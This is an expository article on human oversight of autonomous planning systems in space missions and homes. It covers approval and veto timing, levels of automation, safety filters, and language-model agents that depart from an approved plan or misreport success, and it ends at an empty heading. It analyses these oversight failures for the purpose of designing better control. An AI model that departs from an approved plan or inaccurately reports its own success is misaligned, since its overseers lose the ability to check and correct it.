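# Human oversight of autonomous agents through shared planning, in space missions and smart homes

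## What planning is and where a person can stand in it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A program called a planner receives a description of the present situation, a list of the actions a machine can perform, and a goal. It works out a plan, which specifies the actions that lead from the situation to the goal and their order or timing. A planner can also repair a plan, and a person who builds or repairs plans is called a human planner. Space agencies use planners to organize the work of rovers, spacecraft and astronauts, and the same methods can schedule heating, laundry and car charging in a home.

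Planning matters most for machines that have to work without constant command. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) adopts NASA's definition of autonomy as the ability to achieve goals independently of external control. Such a machine still needs oversight, which means someone must be able to know what it is going to do and what it is doing, and to change or stop it in time. The main difficulty is intervening in time, because watching a machine act reveals a mistake only once the mistake has begun. With an explicit plan, people can read what the machine will do before it acts, object to it, change it or reject it, and afterwards compare the plan with what happened.

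### How a planner works

A classical planning problem has four parts, written ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ in *A Preliminary Case Study of Planning With Complex Transitions* (2021). F is the set of variables that describe the world, A is the set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. A state gives every variable a value. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which change some of the variables. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if, starting from the initial state, each action's preconditions hold when it is reached and the goal holds at the end. In the simplest version, every variable is either true or false. *Domain-independent generation and classification of behavior traces* (2020) also allows numbers, which are needed to describe a machine that depends on a battery and a clock.

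Suppose a rover on Mars has to photograph a rock and send the picture to an orbiter. The orbiter disappears below the horizon in 90 minutes and will not return until the next sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The camera is too cold to use. The battery stands at 70 percent, and the engineers want it never to fall below 15. The deadline and the minimum charge are constraints, conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. The rover has these actions:

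| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the camera | none | camera warm; charge −15; clock +40 minutes |
| Take the picture | camera warm | picture stored; charge −5; clock +10 minutes |
| Transmit | picture stored | picture sent; charge −20; clock +20 minutes |

Only warming can start in the initial state. Warming meets the precondition for taking the picture, and taking the picture meets the precondition for transmitting. The sequence reaches the goal and satisfies both constraints, ending at minute 70 with 30 percent of charge left.

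A person can work that out without software. But if the rover can also drive to a better viewpoint, which takes 30 minutes and 5 percent of charge, the planner must also consider plans that include the drive. It rejects all of those because they end at minute 100. Each new variable at least doubles the number of possible states, and twenty true-or-false variables allow about a million. Because of this growth, *What Automated Planning can do for Business Process Management* (2017) describes the general problem as NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case quickly. Practical planners search selectively, using estimates of how far each state is from the goal, and the same paper reports that they can produce plans with thousands of actions.

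All of this is relative to the model. "Valid" means that the plan works if warming takes 40 minutes and uses 15 percent. A planner cannot detect a number that an engineer typed wrong or a consideration that nobody entered.

### Execution and replanning

Other software carries out a plan by turning each action into commands. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that links each action to a piece of program code, runs the code, and then uses a short test to check whether the expected effect occurred. The system plans again if an action fails or turns up a new goal.

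If the morning is colder than modeled and warming takes 55 minutes, the rover can take its picture later than planned and still finish at minute 85. Moving start times in this way, within limits set beforehand, is called flexible execution. If warming takes 70 minutes, moving start times doesn't help, because the two remaining actions need 30 minutes and the orbiter leaves in 20. The rover then needs replanning, which means making a new plan, or a new part of one, after execution has departed from the old. It might, for example, be able to transmit a small preview in five minutes. But searching for plans can't determine whether a preview is good enough, because that depends on the goal.

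A condition can also stop holding after an action has established it. The heater might switch off, for example, and the camera cool down again before it takes the picture. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats monitoring for such changes as a separate problem, because every check uses resources and the system must choose which preconditions to check and when.

Software can replan faster than people can review its plans. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: Powering Human Exploration of the Moon and Mars*, describes a NASA demonstration in which software ran a simulated space habitat with nobody aboard. It managed plans of 312 steps and reran its solver every five minutes, or sooner if a fault occurred. A person reading every version in full would have had about one second per step. Most steps presumably stayed the same between versions, but a person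 clearly could not approve each new plan line by line at that pace.

### The points at which a person can act

The earliest point at which a person can take part in planning is the goal. People often confuse changing a goal with changing the plan for it. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson describe a prototype that plans the evacuation of a fictitious island. If the user tells the system not to send the truck to Abyss, a town on the island, the people there still need rescuing and the planner must find another way. If the user tells it to forget about the people at Abyss, rescuing them is no longer a goal.

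A person can also add a constraint, or relax one that turns out to be a habit rather than a necessity. For example, if the picture can wait for the next sol, the rover can drive to the better viewpoint. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, in a 2005 paper for the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, note that modellers may forget a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it, which is a good reason to show people a draft early.

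During planning, a person can fix parts of the plan, ask for alternatives, and ask why. A useful "why" question usually compares the plan with an alternative, such as "Why not drive closer first?" The answer is that such a plan would end ten minutes after the orbiter has gone. This is a contrastive explanation, which tells why the plan does one thing rather than another.

The next stage is the approval gate, a point that a plan cannot pass without a person's consent. Its usual weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. During execution, a person can pause, correct or stop the machine. Afterwards, they can compare the plan with the record, but a list of actions alone is of little help for this. Polyak and Tate argue that planning systems should also store the rationale: what each action was for, what depended on it, and which decisions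 led to it.

Two common terms describe a person's role when a system is about to act. A system with a human in the loop does not act until a person has decided. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can veto or stop it. Smith and colleagues take both terms from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. The same machine can operate under both arrangements in one day. Frank describes a laboratory demonstration in which a robot handling test tubes followed a plan that included sending data to the ground and waiting for confirmation to proceed. A person was in the loop at that step, even if nobody intervened in the others.

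A person on the loop must be able to deliver a veto in time. One of the five space-robotics professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed worked on a mission with a signal lag of an hour or more and operations that last a few minutes. A person on that mission can act only before and after an operation, so engineers must decide in advance how much freedom to give the machine, as they have with the planner aboard the Perseverance rover. A veto also doesn't always make an operation safer. Another interviewee described a company that let people abort an operation to increase their trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could have raised the risk. Which decisions should stay with a person therefore depends on delay and stakes, among other things.

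### Mixed-initiative planning

Mixed-initiative planning lies between a person planning alone and software delivering a finished plan. The person and the software can each propose, change or reject parts of the plan. Carbonell used the term "mixed-initiative" in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and planning researchers adopted it in the 1990s. In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, a 1994 technical paper from Edinburgh, Tate described the user and the system as adding constraints to a shared set of partial plans, with neither "in charge" in the software's design.

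*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a system built at the University of Rochester and tried by more than a hundred people. A user playing a railway manager routed trains between American cities by speaking, typing or pointing at a map. In each cycle, the manager and the system settled on one goal, collected constraints on it, and produced a concrete route as soon as they could, which the manager then criticised or accepted. In one recorded dialogue, the system warned that bad weather at Toledo would add five hours. The manager said this was fine, without ever giving a reason. A planner designed to minimise delay would have changed the route against the manager's wishes.

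Ferguson and colleagues concluded, on evidence that is suggestive at best, that a perfect route planner would not have made the rest of the system unnecessary. They had limited the route planner to force conversation, so that it could find only short stretches and chose among them at random. They also analysed an hour of people solving such problems together and found that only 23 percent of the utterances added or refined actions, while 25 percent evaluated or compared options. One informally coded hour is too little to establish these proportions, but it makes it plausible that much of planning consists of finding out what one wants.

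Marti Hearst stated the idea in its most general form in 1999, in her introduction to the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. She wrote that each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best when that is most useful. In 2005 Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan still counted few successful systems in the field, although their own workshop included a paper on MAPGEN, which ground staff used to plan the activities of two Mars rovers.

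### Oversight without accountability, and the reverse

Accountability is the ability to establish afterwards who decided what, on what information, and who must answer for it. Accountability and oversight can each exist without the other, though they are easily confused because a good plan serves both.

In the mission with the hour of lag, nobody on Earth can change or stop an operation once it begins. But if the spacecraft is lost, an inquiry can reconstruct the whole decision, provided the team has archived the plan, the data it relied on, and the name of the person who approved it. These records provide complete accountability but no oversight during the operation.

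Suppose a family of four shares one login to their home's heating system, and each of them can read tomorrow's plan on a phone and cancel any step. Somebody cancels the frost protection, and a pipe bursts. The log records only that "the user" made a change, so the family can't tell from it who did. Tate offered a remedy in 1994, which was to make every change to a plan, whether by a person or by software, through one kind of operation that can record who is responsible. He also separated the authority to plan from the permission to execute, so that drafting a step did not mean ordering it.

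### Regimented settings

In a regimented setting, people work to a schedule, under written rules, and in defined roles, all of which make oversight easier. A written rule can serve as a constraint in the planner, and a reviewer can check the plan against it. Defined roles specify who must approve what and whom the machine should alert. A person who has to step in can follow a rehearsed procedure instead of improvising.

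Mission operations fit this description well. According to Frank, one flight controller monitors a spacecraft's power and another its orientation. For the International Space Station, one team plans the position of the solar arrays and another plans the crew's activities, and they must resolve any conflicts before carrying out the plans. Most spacecraft plans are ready days or weeks ahead. The procedures are explicit enough to automate. One program that starts up and shuts down an experiment rack issues 59 commands, monitors 236 items of data, and covers the duties of three flight controllers. NASA can also simulate problems in advance, and has done so for equipment failures and medical emergencies in a mock deep-space habitat, with communication delays as long as those to Mars. Space remains unpredictable despite this preparation, and faults still force people to replan at short notice.

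Only parts of home life are regimented. School and work impose a timetable, electricity prices may follow a published schedule, and a washing machine comes with a manual. But most household rules are unwritten, and residents may discover that they disagree about a rule only when a machine applies it. Roles are even less clear, since no document specifies whether a teenager or a guest may override the thermostat. Nobody in the house has trained for what to do when the system behaves strangely. A planner can still work well in a home, but the people who supply its goals and approve its plans lack the written rules, clear roles and training that a flight controller relies on.

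### Plans that language models write

Many recent agents are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Software called the harness connects the model to tools and lets its output trigger actions. Such an agent often writes a plan before it starts. An agent asked to handle the rover might well list the same actions as the classical planner, in the same order and in more readable prose.

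Deliberation, according to Nau's (2025) lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, implies among other things a representation of the problem and a solver. In a classical planner, both are open to inspection. Anyone can apply the plan's actions to the initial state one at a time and check whether the charge stays above 15 percent. The language model's list may have no formal model behind it, and so no stated preconditions to check and no figure for the battery. It may still be a good plan, and may even account for something the engineers left out of their model. But unless someone supplies a model that software can test it against, a reviewer has to judge it by reading it, largely regardless of how capable the language model is.

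A language-model agent's plan is also less closely tied to execution. In a system such as *GenPlanX*, the software takes the next action from the plan and calls the matching code. A language-model agent typically chooses a step, observes the result, and uses that result to choose again. Its earlier plan is just more text that may influence the choice, so nothing guarantees that the next action will match the next line of the plan. Departing from the plan is often sensible, as when a tool fails and the agent tries another, but the agent is then doing something different from what the person approved.

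Engineers can use the harness to tighten the link. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of such agents, lists planners, verifiers and approval gates among a harness's possible parts. A harness can refuse any action that is not in the approved plan, which makes approval binding again. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of control, and against asking the model whether it succeeded. For the rover, the second warning means checking whether the picture has reached the orbiter.

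## Choosing which decisions stay with a person

The first practical task is to divide authority between people and software, and it usually makes sense to do this for each kind of decision rather than once for the whole machine. A person can make a decision, approve it, veto it or just be told about it. The people running a Mars rover may want to choose every rock themselves, approve any drive onto loose sand, keep a veto over the order of the day's pictures, and only hear afterwards that a heater switched on. A family may also want different levels of control over the front-door lock and the dishwasher.

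### Levels of automation

Researchers have long ranked such arrangements on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators share control of underwater vehicles with computers, and a widely used list of ten levels goes back to their report. Later writers usually cite the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts without regard to anyone. The four roles map onto the first nine levels:

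| Person's role | Levels | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | 1–4 | Nothing, or lists options, narrows them down, or recommends one | Nothing happens |
| Approves | 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Nothing happens |
| Can veto | 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| Only learns of it | 7–9 | Acts, then reports always (7), on request (8) or when its program selects the event for reporting (9) | The action has already happened |

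Approval and veto differ mainly in what the agent does when the person can't be reached (last column). If the radio link fails, a rover that needs approval stands still, while one subject only to a veto carries on. Waiting is usually the safer default for a drive, but the wrong one for a heater that keeps a battery or water pipe from freezing.

Parasuraman and colleagues also rate a machine's level of automation separately for four stages, rather than giving it a single level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A rover could photograph and rank every rock in view by itself while a scientist still picks the target. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging each level first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload and skills, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

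### The European levels, E1 to E4

European space agencies and industry associations maintain common engineering standards under the name ECSS. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for the routine operations of an uncrewed spacecraft:

- **E1:** People on the ground control the spacecraft in real time, and it stores commands only for safety purposes.
- **E2:** The spacecraft runs a timetable of commands that people on the ground wrote and sent up.
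- **E3:** The spacecraft can also respond to events and run stored control procedures.
- **E4:** The spacecraft works towards goals and can replan to reach them.

At E2, the rover with the cold camera would try to take its picture at minute 40 whether or not the camera was warm. At E3, it could wait until the temperature sensor showed that the camera was warm. At E4, it could look for a new plan if warming took so long that the old one no longer worked.

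A single level still doesn't fully describe which decisions stay with people. An E2 spacecraft may switch off a faulty unit without human approval, because ECSS treats faults separately. The lowest part of the system that can handle a fault does so, with the ground as the last resort. ECSS has another scale, D1 and D2, for how much data the spacecraft can store on board. It also requires that people on the ground can switch each autonomous function on or off individually, so two spacecraft at the same level may leave different decisions to people.

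The word "level" is ambiguous. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues list four things it can refer to: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems run by themselves, when the system overrides manual control, and how long it operates alone. A rover that drives ten metres on command but can survive a year without contact is at a low level by the first measure and a high level by the last. Level 6 also doesn't specify the length of the veto period, though a person has much less chance to intervene in two seconds than in two hours.

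These models may also not describe how operators behave in complex systems, a doubt that Jamieson and Skraaning share with the human-factors researcher Kaber in their reply to him. The scales are useful for recording how decisions are divided between a person and an agent, but they are a weak basis for choosing that division.

### Moving authority during operation

Adjustable autonomy means that a system's level of autonomy can change while it runs. According to Dorais and colleagues, a user, another system or the autonomous system itself may make the change. They imagine a Mars rover that drives itself across dull, easy ground until it reaches something interesting or treacherous. An astronaut at the Mars base then takes over the steering, or perhaps only the camera, while the software still guards against draining the battery or tipping the rover over. One argument for this design is that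 engineers can build a system that requests help more easily than one that handles everything itself.

In *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues describe a planner that assigns control of each task to a person or to software, and lets the user change the assignment during execution. They built a planning application like this for a 90-day test in which four people lived in a sealed chamber and plants renewed part of their air. When someone entered the plant chamber to sow or harvest, the planner notified the control software, which stopped removing oxygen and injecting carbon dioxide. When the plan included a test for gas contaminants, it could not proceed until a person supplied the result. Schreckenghost and colleagues also want people involved whenever replanning would change goals or constraints.

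Moving authority between people and software creates a risk that a person will be wrong about which of them has it. For example, a person may believe that a function is off when the software has resumed it without notice. Under the ECSS rule for normal operation, a function that the ground has disabled stays disabled until the ground enables it again, even if the spacecraft changes mode. A home needs the same rule for a resident who switches off automatic heating before going to bed.

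Authority can also shift from one mission to the next. One professional whom Smith and colleagues interviewed planned to rely heavily on human control for the first flight of a new technology, then use data from that flight to build more autonomy into later ones.

### Delegating by plays and policies

In the 2005 workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Christopher Miller (not the Miller of *TRAINS-95*) proposed a way to hand over authority in larger pieces. He took the idea from sports teams, where a coach calls a named play from a playbook and the players work out the details. His approach is unrelated to NASA's scheduling tool, which is also called Playbook.

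Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate. A supervisor can state a goal, name a plan, rule out certain actions or states, require certain ones, or supply a policy that ranks outcomes. Each gives the subordinate, human or machine, a different duty. A subordinate given a goal may use any available means, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome, and both must report if they can't comply. So a supervisor who names a plan but really cares about the goal withholds the authority the subordinate needs to adapt.

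His worked example is a prototype for planning missions of unmanned combat aircraft. The user picks the play "airfield denial", which is already defined in the software as flying in, attacking and flying out. The user must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then let the software complete the plan or specify further details, down to the aircraft's formation. Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports that no plan is possible.

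A policy covers decisions that nobody can list in advance. In Miller's second system, a commander assigns values to types of messages competing for bandwidth on a military network. Requests for weather information might get 0.2, but weather requests from a reconnaissance task, from a particular satellite to a particular division, might get 0.8. The software applies the more specific rule first and allots bandwidth according to the values. One decision by the commander settles every later request that matches, which is efficient, but a badly chosen value affects all of those requests. Neither system was complete in 2005, and the examples are better evidence that people can delegate this way than that doing so improves decisions.

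### Delay and the time for a veto

Who should make a decision depends mostly on how long signals take, whether anyone can undo the result, who has the relevant information, and how often the decision comes up. Signal delay is the easiest of these to use in calculations.

Suppose a spacecraft announces an action at minute 0. The message takes *d* minutes to reach Earth, a person takes *t* minutes to decide, and the answer takes another *d* minutes to return. If *P* is the minute after which nobody can stop or undo the action, a veto works only if

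*P* > 2*d* + *t*

The one-way delay between Earth and Mars varies from roughly 4 to 24 minutes. (Dorais and colleagues give a slightly lower maximum, 40 minutes for the round trip.) A veto from Earth therefore arrives at these times:

| One-way delay | Decision takes 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | minute 10 | minute 18 | minute 38 |
| 12 minutes | minute 26 | minute 34 | minute 54 |
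| 24 minutes | minute 50 | minute 58 | minute 78 |

The rover's plan took 70 minutes, and the orbiter was due to disappear after 90. If the team needs ten minutes to decide and the rover holds the entire plan until a veto could have arrived, then at the shortest delay the rover starts at minute 18 and finishes at minute 88. At the longest delay it starts at minute 58, and the orbiter disappears before the rover can send anything.

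But not every step needs a veto. Suppose only taking the picture is irreversible, because it overwrites an older one. Warming the camera uses some charge but does no other harm, so the rover can announce the picture at minute 0 and start warming the camera immediately. The camera is ready at minute 40, but the rover waits until just after minute 58 so that the team can veto the picture even at the longest delay. If the camera stays warm, the rover then takes the picture and finishes transmitting it at about minute 88.

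An approval takes the same minimum time, 2*d* + *t*. It can be quicker in practice, because the rover can proceed as soon as the approval arrives, whereas under a veto it must wait until the period ends. The advantage of a veto is that the action still happens if nobody answers.

The decision time *t* also includes the time before anyone looks at the message. In a home, *d* is almost zero, but a notification sent at two in the morning may wait until seven. Under ECSS, mission designers set a minimum number of hours for the ground to react, and no situation may require a faster reaction. For deep-space missions, the typical period of normal operation without any contact is 10 days plus the longest time the Sun interferes with the signal. If a decision falls within such a period, people can only make it in advance.

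### Reversibility, information and pace

A mistaken decision does more harm when it can't be reversed. ECSS separates functions that can permanently damage the mission if they run at the wrong time from functions that can harm only their own part of the spacecraft. Any system could reasonably start with this division and have people decide on the first group wherever communication delay allows. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in the volume by Ferguson and colleagues, likewise recommend final human approval when the stakes are high. When an irreversible decision must be made before a signal can reach a person and return, as in a landing on Mars, people can still choose the site and the conditions for attempting it, but the machine has to decide the rest.

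People and agents often each have information the other lacks. The contaminant test in the sealed chamber was left to a person because only a person had the result. One interviewee told Smith and colleagues that a human check was worth having because people on the ground could verify what the satellite's sensors reported. Others pointed out that spacecraft often can't send much data to the ground, which favours deciding on board when time is short. In a home, the temperature sensors may be excellent, but only the residents know that a baby is sleeping in the spare room tonight.

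The number of decisions per hour sets a limit that no amount of training removes. If each takes five minutes, one person can make twelve in an hour and do nothing else. Above that rate, people have to decide about groups of decisions, through plays, policies or limits. (Law may require a human overseer in any case, whatever these criteria suggest.)

### The case of STARS

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In its hypothetical mission, satellites inspect another spacecraft at close range. A neural network trained in simulation by trial and reward steers each satellite, and a person on the loop supervises.

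A filter sits between the network and the thrusters. Engineers write each safety limit as a function *h* of the satellite's state, with *h* ≥ 0 as long as the satellite is within the limit. If the network's command would keep every *h* at or above zero, the filter passes it on. If not, one version of the filter substitutes the closest permitted command, and another switches to a backup controller. The programme combined both versions to enforce 14 limits at once, including limits on separation, speed, temperature and fuel. The operator can change the limits, rank them or turn them off, choose among several trained networks, and override the network with scripted commands.

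Hobbs and colleagues justify this arrangement mainly by cost and scale. They expect autonomy to reduce the labour of operating satellites, let a few people supervise many of them, and save effort where an operation doesn't need human input. They also expect the filter to make autonomy safer.

The pace of decisions strongly supports having a person set the limits rather than approve each command. Tests on spacecraft processors showed that the network and filter could run up to ten times a second, which would mean 36,000 commands an hour, too many for anyone to approve. This division also suits the information available to each side, since the operator knows whether the mission should save fuel or time, and the satellite has its own position and speed.

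Signal delay adds little support to the argument, because near Earth it is only a fraction of a second. Whether an operator can override in time depends on noticing the problem, having contact with a ground station, and how late a collision can still be avoided. One of the limits may give the operator more time. It requires that a satellite that loses its thrusters not drift into the other spacecraft over an extended period. The limit is meant to protect against faults, but it also keeps switching off the thrusters a safe response to other problems. An operator who turns the limit off may lose both the protection and the extra time.

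The case is weakest where it relies on the operator, who is supposed to recognise when conditions fall outside a network's training, which is difficult to judge from a screen. Hobbs and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation, on drones that imitated satellites, and on flight-type processors, but left studies of operators for later. They had also hoped to let operators change the weighting of goals during the mission, but the method wasn't mature enough. Once operators have chosen a network, they have few ways to direct its specific actions. The evidence so far supports letting software steer within limits set by people, but does not yet support relying on the override to prevent an accident.

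### Decisions that people can't make

A decision is badly allocated when the person assigned to it lacks the time or data to make it. Such an allocation usually looks fine on paper because it names a person. One case from the interviews by Smith and colleagues is the abort command that could have raised the risk of an operation. In another, designers gave astronauts tasks that didn't need them, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. That is a good reason to assign the tasks, as long as nobody counts them as a safeguard.

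For a small crew, the first limit on approving decisions is time. Dozens of people monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock. In the Mars schedule that Dorais and colleagues reproduce, each crew member has one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair combined. If each approval took five minutes, 72 approvals would use up the six hours a day available to a crew of six. Simply moving the ground's decisions to the crew would therefore solve the problem of delay but overload the crew.

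The opposite mistake is to leave a person with almost nothing to decide until something goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. People who only watch tend to lose track of the situation, so *t* may be much longer than assumed in the timing calculation, and a veto that looked adequate may fail.

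A team can find most of these faults in the records of a working system. Vetoes that arrive after the step has become irreversible show that the person had too little time. Approvals that come faster than anyone could read the proposals show that there are too many of them or that people have stopped checking. Frequent requests for more information suggest that the decision has gone to someone who lacks the information to make it. The team can then delay the irreversible step, send the decision to someone closer to the situation, or ask the person for a limit or policy beforehand. If none of these is possible, it is better to assign the decision openly to the software, and hold the people who set its limits responsible for them, than to keep a person in a role that nobody could perform.

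## Turning what people want into goals and constraints

A planner can use an instruction only if software can test a plan against it. It can't use "Get a good picture and look after the battery" until somebody specifies which rock to photograph, from how close, and how much charge must remain. People therefore have to restate what they want as goals, constraints and preferences, and they can lose part of the meaning when they do.

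### Hard constraints, weights and priorities

The rover's deadline and minimum charge were hard constraints, so every plan had to meet them. The planner also tries to satisfy preferences, or soft constraints, but it may accept a plan that violates one, usually with a penalty in points that the operator has set as the preference's weight. An operator can also rank goals by priority without assigning them numbers.

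Weights and priorities can lead to different plans. Suppose the rover has enough charge to photograph either a cliff or two small rocks, and the scientists value the cliff at 60 points and the rocks at 40 and 35. A planner that adds up weights photographs the rocks, for 75 points. One that follows strict priorities photographs the cliff, because no number of lower goals can make up for losing the top one. Priorities are easier to state, since the scientists don't have to justify scoring one rock 40 and the other 35, but they work badly when several modest results are worth more than one good one.

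If operators make too many constraints hard, they find out quickly because the planner reports that no plan exists. They are less likely to notice when they make too many soft, because the planner still returns a plan, which may violate a constraint they meant to keep.

Instructions also differ in which part of the planning problem they change. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, sort them into four categories, with examples about a robot arm that stacks blocks:

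- An **initial constraint** changes the starting situation, for example by putting all the blocks on the table.
- A **goal constraint** changes what must be true at the end.
- An **action constraint** restricts what the robot does, for example by requiring it to move the yellow block straight after the red one.
- A **state constraint** restricts the situations it may pass through, such as a ban on stacks higher than one block.

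In the sample problem, the robot has to put the blue block on the red one, so the ban on stacks leaves no valid plan. It helps to decide whether a request is a goal or a constraint before formalizing it. "Look after the battery" could mean finishing the day with 50 percent charge (a goal) or never falling below 15 percent (a state constraint), and a plan can satisfy either while violating the other.

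### A formula, and a plan that defeats it

Many instructions concern the whole course of a plan rather than its end. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if … then". G *p* means *p* holds at every moment, F *p* means it holds at some moment, X *p* means it holds at the next moment, and *p* U *q* means *p* holds until *q* does.

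Suppose an operator says "never start a drive without charge to survive the night". The heaters use 40 percent of the battery overnight and 15 percent has to remain at dawn, so the team takes "charge to survive the night" to mean 55 percent. The instruction becomes the drive formula:

G (start_drive → charge ≥ 55)

At every moment, if the rover starts a drive, its charge must be at least 55 percent. This is a faithful translation. Now suppose it is late afternoon, the battery stands at 70 percent with too little sunlight left to recharge it, and the orbiter will stay in view for two hours. The planner proposes to photograph the rock from the better viewpoint:

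| Step | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|
| Drive to the viewpoint | 65% |
| Warm the camera | 50% |
| Take the picture | 45% |
| Transmit | 25% |

The rover starts its only drive with 70 percent, so the plan satisfies the formula. But the heaters need 40 percent, and the battery runs flat during the night. The operator wanted the battery to last the night and presumably mentioned the drive because driving usually empties it. In this plan, the drive uses no more charge than taking the picture and much less than warming the camera or transmitting.

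The team might try a sunset formula instead:

G (sunset → charge ≥ 55)

This doesn't work either if the plan ends at minute 100 and the sun sets an hour later. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" half is false, and within this plan the sun never sets. So the team must also require the plan to last until sunset:

F sunset ∧ G (sunset → charge ≥ 55)

With this longer formula, the planner reports that it can't photograph the rock and transmit the picture before nightfall. Leaving out the drive doesn't help, because the other three steps still bring the charge down to 30 percent. The team now has to decide whether the picture can wait, a choice it didn't know it faced when it was using the drive formula.

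### Intent that forms during planning

In that example, people learned what the instruction should have been by looking at a plan. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* that Mars operators normally work out what they want this way. They interviewed ten people from the Curiosity and Perseverance rover operations teams for 45 to 90 minutes each. Nine worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Six had worked on both missions and four only on Curiosity, and seven were veterans of Mars operations. Seven coordinated between teams and five did engineering work; some did both.

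The teams set milestones for the next two or three months, draft a rough plan for the next three to five sols, and write an exact plan that usually covers one sol. Scientists first estimate roughly what they could observe and what resources they will have. As data arrives from the rover and engineers run simulations, the possible plans become clearer, the teams negotiate, and the requests change. Chan and colleagues call this an "iterative comparison of possible futures", through which scientists gradually come to understand their own intent.

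Much of this depends on people who carry information between groups. When the researchers sorted quotations from the interviews under three headings, about 40 percent concerned connecting science and engineering, 31 percent keeping the teams to their priorities and deadlines, and 28 percent keeping everyone's knowledge up to date. One interviewee described hearing two requests that sounded slightly contradictory and taking them back to the team to clarify. The missions created some of the coordinating roles only months after operations began, when the need became apparent.

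Ten interviews can't establish how often intent changes, and the percentages count quotations rather than hours of work. The interviews also don't show whether scientists' preferences change during planning or whether scientists know their preferences all along and only learn which options are available, since both would look like intent forming gradually. Either way, a system that asks only once is likely to miss something, because people can't easily rank an option that hasn't occurred to them. This is true even if their preferences are fixed and a system could, in principle, collect them once and apply them to whatever options turned up.

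Chan and colleagues object to planning research that assumes people have stated their intent perfectly before planning begins. People know least about what is possible at the start, so a system would do better to treat their first answer as a draft, show them a few plans that follow from it, and ask again. Communication delay rules out this kind of exchange with a spacecraft in deep space, but the mission team can hold it on the ground with a copy of the planner and send up only the final result.

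### Conveying intent to a spacecraft

JPL staff have designed a process along these lines for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe four tools for stating intent, all of them mock-ups:

- **Science Planning** lets scientists search upcoming flybys for chances to observe a target and add the observation as a goal. A goal can be conditional, such as a second look at a spot only if the spacecraft detects a plume erupting there.
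- **Metric Definition** records what counts as progress. If a campaign needs ten plumes, each one observed might count for 10 percent.
- **Variability Definition** records what the team is unsure of, such as how many plumes there are or how likely the camera is to fail.
- **Task Network** displays all the goals as linked tasks, with their priorities, order and use of resources. The team sends this network to the spacecraft.

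Scientists don't have to learn the planner's language, because software translates what they enter in the first tool into tasks for the last.

The tools require information that mission teams don't usually write down. According to Castano and colleagues, relationships between goals, including which matters more, currently emerge in team discussions. That works when the team makes every plan itself, but an onboard planner that has to choose between finishing a map and photographing a sudden plume needs the priorities in advance.

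The process also changes how scientists negotiate. On a conventional mission, they cut observations until the plan fits. Here they can rank their goals by priority and send more than the spacecraft can achieve, accepting that it will probably never reach the lowest ones. Before sending anything, the team checks the goals with a copy of the onboard planner, runs simulations under randomly varied conditions, adjusts the goals, and repeats these steps.

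Six people tried this over three days, playing an operations team. In their scenario, a newly discovered plume competed with observations already in the plan. Two of the six belonged to the project and knew the scenario beforehand. The participants were generally able to do their tasks. In one simulated outcome, with a 2 percent likelihood, the spacecraft captured every plume of interest, but the scientists learned of it only when they reached the most detailed simulations. One of them said a real team might have spent a month arguing on the assumption that this was impossible. Another scientist agreed to add a new observation and saw the chance of an existing one fall from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that the change had compromised the original observation, although it would probably still happen.

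A ranking doesn't record how much risk to one observation people will accept to get another, so they also need to see the odds of each observation succeeding. It also doesn't guarantee that higher-priority targets will be captured. When the organisers simulated a camera reset, the spacecraft captured only the lower-priority of the older targets. The study gives some reason to think that experienced operators can work this way, but it used a single simple scenario, and a facilitator clicked through the mock-ups for them. It can't show whether a mission would get better science.

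### Adding knowledge the planner lacks

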